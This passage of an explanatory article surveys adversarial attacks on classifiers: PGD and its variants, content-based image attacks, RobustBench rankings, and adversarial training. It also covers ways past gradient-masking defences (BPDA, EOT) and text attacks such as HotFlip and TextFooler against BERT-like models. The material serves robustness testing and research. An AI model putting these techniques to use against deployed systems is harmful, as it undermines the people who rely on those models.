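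Some content-based attacks are simpler than PGD. SemanticAdv and a grid search over rotations need neither a derivative nor a second network. ColorFool and Adversarial Content Attack need more components because they must keep the picture plausible while making large changes. PGD avoids this problem by keeping its changes small, so its simplicity comes largely from the norm budget, and norms are an imperfect guide to what a picture shows.

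Bassett and colleagues also show that an attack can partly account for human vision and remain almost as simple as FGSM. Their Color-Aware method converts the picture to Lab, the colour space that ColorFool uses, and takes one gradient step there. Every pixel moves the same distance, in the direction of its own gradient. If the derivatives for a pixel's three Lab values are 0.3, 0 and 0.4, the gradient's length is 0.5, so a budget of 5 changes the values by 3, 0 and 4. An optional edge detector reduces the change in smooth areas, where people notice it more easily. The method is still a pixel attack and needs no iterative search or additional network.

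A simple attack can still take a lot of computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) tests its models on only a quarter of the CIFAR test images, because each adversarial example takes dozens of forward and backward passes. The resulting accuracies are about half a percentage point higher than the published ones for the same models.

### One template, many attacks

The formula behind PGD has interchangeable parts. An attacker can choose one of four norms, aim for any mistake or a particular one, and look for either the largest loss or the smallest change. These choices give 16 combinations, or 48 with a choice of three losses (cross-entropy, the difference of logits and DLR).

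Gradient-based attacks can also be applied to any differentiable model. To attack a speech recogniser, the attacker adjusts the sound wave to lower the loss for a chosen sentence. To attack an object detector, which draws boxes around objects and labels them, the attacker raises the training loss for the boxes and labels. Xu, Ma and colleagues describe similar attacks on audio, text and graphs. They treat images as the standard case because people can easily see whether two pictures look alike and image classifiers have a simpler structure than models in other domains.

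The gradient update carries over to audio, graph and text models more easily than the limit on perturbation size does. A small change to a sound wave may be obvious in a quiet passage and inaudible in a loud one, so an L-infinity limit on the change is a poor measure of what a listener notices. Graphs and text cause a further problem because they are discrete, so an attacker has to add or remove whole links and replace whole letters.

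An additional pixel attack is useful if it succeeds where the others fail, but many add little. In AttackBench, four of the 20 attacks took all eight first places. When Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on their CIFAR-10 network with Carlini and Wagner's loss, the network's accuracy was 46.8% after 30 steps, compared with 45.8% after 20 steps with cross-entropy, so changing the loss gained nothing. However, Croce and Hein found that a different loss nearly halved the remaining accuracy of a defence with vanishing gradients.

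The variety of pixel attacks is also a weak reason to prefer them over content-based ones. All 48 combinations add a perturbation to the pixels, and within the usual budgets none of them tests whether a model can recognise a rotated bus or a blue banana. An attacker who uses a colour curve or a deformation instead gets a different kind of test and can still use the gradient to optimise the change. Most of the content-based attacks described earlier do this.

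### A budget that others can reuse

A budget of 8/255 in the L-infinity norm means the same thing in every laboratory, and RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, depends on this. Its organisers started it because thousands of papers on adversarial robustness had appeared and it was unclear which defences worked. They run AutoAttack with the same budget on every model and also accept results from attacks designed for a particular defence. They rank each model by its lowest accuracy under any of these attacks.

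In April 2026, RobustBench listed 98 defended models and one undefended model for CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 budget. Three of them show the range:

| Model | Clean images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| First place, published in 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Mądry and colleagues, published in 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |

The gain of almost 30 points since 2018 is meaningful because both defended models were tested on the same images, with the same budget and standard attacks. The leading model also trained on 300 million synthetic images, so the ranking compares whole systems, not just training methods. Even this model misclassifies about a quarter of the attacked images, although they are small and come from only ten classes.

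A content-based attack can also have a numerical budget. Limits of 30 degrees of rotation and 3 pixels of translation are easy to reproduce, and Engstrom and colleagues used them to compare several networks. ColorFool is harder to standardise because its colour limits depend on how a segmentation network divides the image, so using a different network would change which colours are allowed. For visible damage such as noise and blur, RobustBench uses CIFAR-10-C, a fixed set of altered images. This test is reproducible, but it doesn't involve searching for the change that harms a particular model most.

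The common budget also limits what the ranking measures. Hsiung and colleagues found that rankings under AutoAttack correlated only weakly with rankings under their combined content changes. The robustness score also leaves out the loss of accuracy on clean images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared the clean accuracy of 186 RobustBench models with that of undefended models of the same or a similar design. The average loss ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points across four combinations of dataset and budget.

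### An attack at every training step

Ordinary training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training lowers the average loss on the worst permitted version of each image:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

PGD tries to find the inner maximum, and training performs the outer minimization. If the inner maximum were small enough for every possible image, no permitted perturbation could fool the model. But PGD finds a high loss, not necessarily the highest, and training covers only a sample of images, so this training does not guarantee a robust model.

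For each batch of images, Mądry and colleagues run PGD, replace the images with their adversarial versions, and update the weights as usual. Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation theory, shows that a small enough update that lowers the loss at the current worst perturbation also lowers the worst-case loss, even though changing the weights can change which perturbation is worst. Suppose the worst perturbation gives a loss of 2.0, and all clearly different perturbations give at most 1.5. A small enough change in the weights cannot make any of those the new worst case, so lowering the loss at the current worst case lowers the maximum.

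The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum. Neither assumption holds for real networks, but Mądry and colleagues still found that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training. PGD suits adversarial training because its runs end at local maxima with similar loss, so a single run usually comes close to the best of many. Restarts are unnecessary because each image gets a new random start every time it comes up in training.

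Adversarial training with seven PGD steps takes eight forward and backward passes per update, compared with one in ordinary training. FGSM would need only two, but training with it failed when the perturbation budget was large. The networks learned to handle the narrow set of patterns that FGSM produces and had no resistance to PGD. Very small networks trained with PGD assigned every image to the same class, while larger networks could learn both to classify images and to resist the attack.

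Most content-based attacks are too slow for adversarial training. At 125 seconds per image, Adversarial Content Attack would need about 72 days on one graphics processor to process 50,000 training images once. But content-based attacks that adjust only a few settings are fast enough. Hsiung and colleagues trained networks on changes to hue, brightness and rotation, using a few gradient steps per image. Adversarial training therefore favours fast attacks, including content-based ones.

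### When the gradient misleads

A gradient-based attack can fail because the model is robust or because its gradient is useless to the attacker. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted that year by ICLR, a leading conference. All nine papers claimed or argued that their defences resisted attackers with full access to the model, but none proved this mathematically. Seven relied on gradients that gave attackers little help. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these completely and one partly, within the limits on attackers that the original papers had set.

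A defence may contain a step with no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns a brightness of 0.66 into the code 1111110000. Raising the brightness to 0.68 leaves the code unchanged, so the derivative is zero, even though raising it past 0.7 would change a digit. The attacker can use the real encoding in the forward pass and the derivative of a smooth approximation in the backward pass, a technique called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

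A defence may also change the picture or the network at random, so the gradient can differ from run to run. Athalye and colleagues average the gradient over many random runs at each step, a method known as expectation over transformation (EOT). Suppose four runs give derivatives of 5, −3, 4 and −2 for the same pixel value. Two have the wrong sign, but the average of all four is 1, so the attacker should raise the value.

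The remaining cause is a very long computation. Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of successive steps, so if each of 100 steps halves the gradient, it shrinks to about $10^{-30}$ of its original size. An attacker can avoid this by rewriting the problem in terms of other variables or by using BPDA to skip the long computation.

The table shows four of the defences, tested on different datasets and budgets.

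| Defence | Accuracy in the earlier evaluation | Accuracy under the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Image quilting and other input transformations | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which cleans images with a generative model | 46% | 9% |

The input transformations included bit reduction and JPEG compression, two of the filters that weakened BIM in the FilterFool experiments. BPDA defeats both by ignoring the filter on the backward pass. The earlier filter results therefore apply only to attackers who do not know about the filter or do not adapt to it.

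Thermometer encoding also shows that adversarial training can work poorly when the attack used in training is weak. Its developers trained the network against their own attack on the encoded inputs, and the network resisted that attack well. Under the stronger attack, it did worse than the network of Mądry and colleagues, which had no special encoding. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two defences in the study that did not rely on misleading gradients.

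### Checks on the gradient

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack is failing because of the gradient:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an attack with many steps.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
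- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

Each of these signs contradicts what a working white-box attack should do. For example, an attacker with full access can ignore the gradients and run the black-box attack, so a better black-box result means that the white-box attack is missing inputs the network misclassifies. The signs can appear even when nobody tried to hide the gradient. Square Attack beat PGD under an L2 budget on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, and ten random rotations and shifts beat 200 gradient steps on ordinary networks.

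A defence can also show none of the signs and still depend on a misleading gradient. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) tested a defence that adds random noise inside an adversarially trained network and passes all five checks. On 100 ImageNet classes with a budget of 4/255, one version of the noise raised a ResNet-50's accuracy under PGD from 50.9% to 60.6%. When the attacker averaged 25 gradients at each step, accuracy fell to 44.5%, lower than without the noise. The same pattern appeared in all 16 comparisons, across two kinds of network and two budgets.

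AutoAttack can overestimate robustness even for leading models. A recent example at the top of RobustBench's ranking involves MeanSparse, which modifies a trained network by removing small variations in its internal values. Adding MeanSparse to a model of the same design as the current leader appeared to raise accuracy under AutoAttack to 75.28%, and Bunzel's comparison ranks the resulting model as the most robust on that basis. With BPDA, its accuracy falls to 73.10%, slightly below the leader's 73.71%. RobustBench reports a similar drop on CIFAR-100, from 44.78% to 42.25%. The overestimates in these cases are only 2 or 3 points.

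Software can automate part of the checking. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports a test that flagged 11 of 12 configurations known to have misleading gradients. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be as low as 64%, so the test is better suited to detecting misleading gradients than to ruling them out.

### Classifiers trained by reward

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* is a recent test of these checks. In its experiments, a classifier picks a label partly at random during training and receives a reward of 1 if the label is correct. On CIFAR-10, a six-layer network trained this way classified 88.5% of clean images correctly, compared with 90.7% after ordinary training. The difference was much larger under PGD with an L2 budget of 7.0, as the first row of the table shows. The columns headed "adversarial" give results for networks that were also trained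 on images made with FGSM.

| Attack | Ordinary | Ordinary, adversarial | Reward | Reward, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L2 budget 7.0 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 55.8% | 48.6% |
| Images made on the ordinary network | Source | 9.5% | 8.3% | 30.9% |
| APGD with cross-entropy | 15.4% | 24.9% | 16.7% | 36.3% |
| Square Attack | 11.6% | 19.6% | 12.0% | 32.4% |

The reward-trained network only appeared robust. Images made on the ordinary network, with the same norm and budget, cut the reward-trained network's accuracy to 8.3%. An attacker with no access to the network therefore did far better than one with its gradients, which is one of the five signs. Another sign is that increasing the budget had little effect. Raising it from 0.5 to 7.0 lowered accuracy under PGD only from 71.2% to 55.8%, although a budget of 7.0 is enough to change every value by about 32 brightness steps.

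The study similarly concludes that reward training makes adversarial examples harder to find but doesn't remove them. On the ordinary network, successive attack gradients pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.8. On the reward-trained network, the cosine was about −0.2, so each step tended to undo part of the one before. The gradients were also smaller, but PGD rescales them before each step, so their size alone cannot explain why the attack failed. The choice of norm also matters. With an L-infinity budget of 8/255, ordinary PGD was enough to remove most of the reward-trained network's advantage, leaving it with 15.8% accuracy, compared with 13.4% for the ordinary network.

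Robustness held up better when reward training was combined with adversarial training. The combined network was more accurate than the adversarially trained ordinary network under all four attacks in the table, including Square Attack. However, its 48.6% accuracy under PGD overstates its robustness, because adversarial images made using the adversarially trained ordinary network reduced its accuracy to 22.6%. The study did not test attacks designed specifically for reward-trained networks, so its true accuracy under attack may be even lower.

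### Letters and words

Gradients lose one of their main advantages on text, because an attacker cannot change a letter slightly towards another letter. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) uses the gradient to choose among whole-letter replacements. The target model takes a news story as a sequence of letters and assigns it to one of four topics. It represents each letter as a list of zeros with a single 1 at that letter's place in the alphabet. Replacing one letter with another moves the 1, so the estimated rise in the loss is the loss's derivative for the new letter minus its derivative for the old one. If these are 0.9 and 0.2, the estimate is 0.7.

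One forward and one backward pass give this estimate for every possible swap. A 200-character story written in a 70-character alphabet has 13,800 possible single swaps, and testing each one would take a separate forward pass. The estimate can be wrong because a gradient can't reliably predict the effect of a change as large as a swap. HotFlip therefore keeps several promising sequences of edits and computes a new gradient after each edit. *White-to-Black* (2019) notes that the amount of computation depends heavily on how this search works.

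In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" made the classifier label a story about Soweto "Sci/Tech" instead of "World", with 95% confidence. HotFlip fooled the undefended classifier on 98.2% of the stories. Training on HotFlip's swaps reduced this rate to 69.3%, while training on random swaps reduced it only to 95.6%, so the gradient was useful for defence as well as attack. Readers could usually still name the topic of the altered stories, with a median accuracy of 85.7%, compared with 87.5% for the originals.

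Replacing whole words is harder because the meaning may change. If "good" becomes "bad" in a film review, the correct label changes. When Ebrahimi and colleagues applied HotFlip to a classifier of film reviews, they allowed a replacement only if the two words had similar representations and the same part of speech. With one or two replacements per review, they found just 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the reviews the model had classified correctly. In one, replacing "good" with "terrific" in a very negative review changed the model's prediction.

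*Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) introduced TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with synonyms without using gradients. It removes each word in turn to measure how much the model's score depends on it, then tries synonyms for the most important words. The list of plausible synonyms is short, so an attacker can test them with queries, much as a grid search tests a few hundred rotations. A gradient would reduce the number of queries, but it would not help decide whether two words mean the same thing.

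A later attack of this kind, in *A Context Aware Approach for Generating Natural Language Attacks* (2020), succeeded more than 90% of the time on all the classifiers tested. This does not show that queries work better than gradients for words, because HotFlip was tested on a different model and could replace only one or two words. According to the 2020 paper, some of the replacements are not true synonyms, so the success rate may include texts whose meaning changed. The paper also reports that the attack is slow because it queries the model for every word.

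Letter swaps and synonyms suit different tests. Letter swaps leave obvious typing errors that a spelling checker could often correct, but readers can usually recover the meaning. Synonyms avoid these errors, but someone has to check that they preserve the meaning.

### Matching the attack to the purpose

The best attack depends on which changes the model has to withstand and how much of the model the tester can see. Developers who want a robustness score to compare with published ones should use a gradient-based pixel attack, but checking whether a camera system still works on tilted or discoloured pictures requires a content-based attack.

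| Purpose | Suitable method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compare a defence with published ones | AutoAttack with a standard budget, then an attack adapted to the defence | Others can reproduce the first test, and the second can expose a misleading gradient |
| Train a network to resist small pixel changes | PGD with a few steps | It is cheap enough to repeat for every batch |
| Find out whether the gradient is misleading | Square Attack, transferred images, averaged gradients | The first two do not use the defence's gradient, and averaging removes random noise |
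| Test rotations and shifts | Grid search | There are few settings, and gradient steps get stuck |
| Test changes in colour or shape | A content-based attack that follows gradients | There are too many settings to guess, and a norm budget excludes most of these changes |
| Test a model that cannot be inspected | Queries, or images from a surrogate | The tester has no gradient for the model itself |
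| Test a text classifier for typing errors | HotFlip | One gradient ranks every possible swap |
| Test a text classifier for rewording | Synonym search, with people checking the meaning | There are few candidates, and the gradient does not measure meaning |
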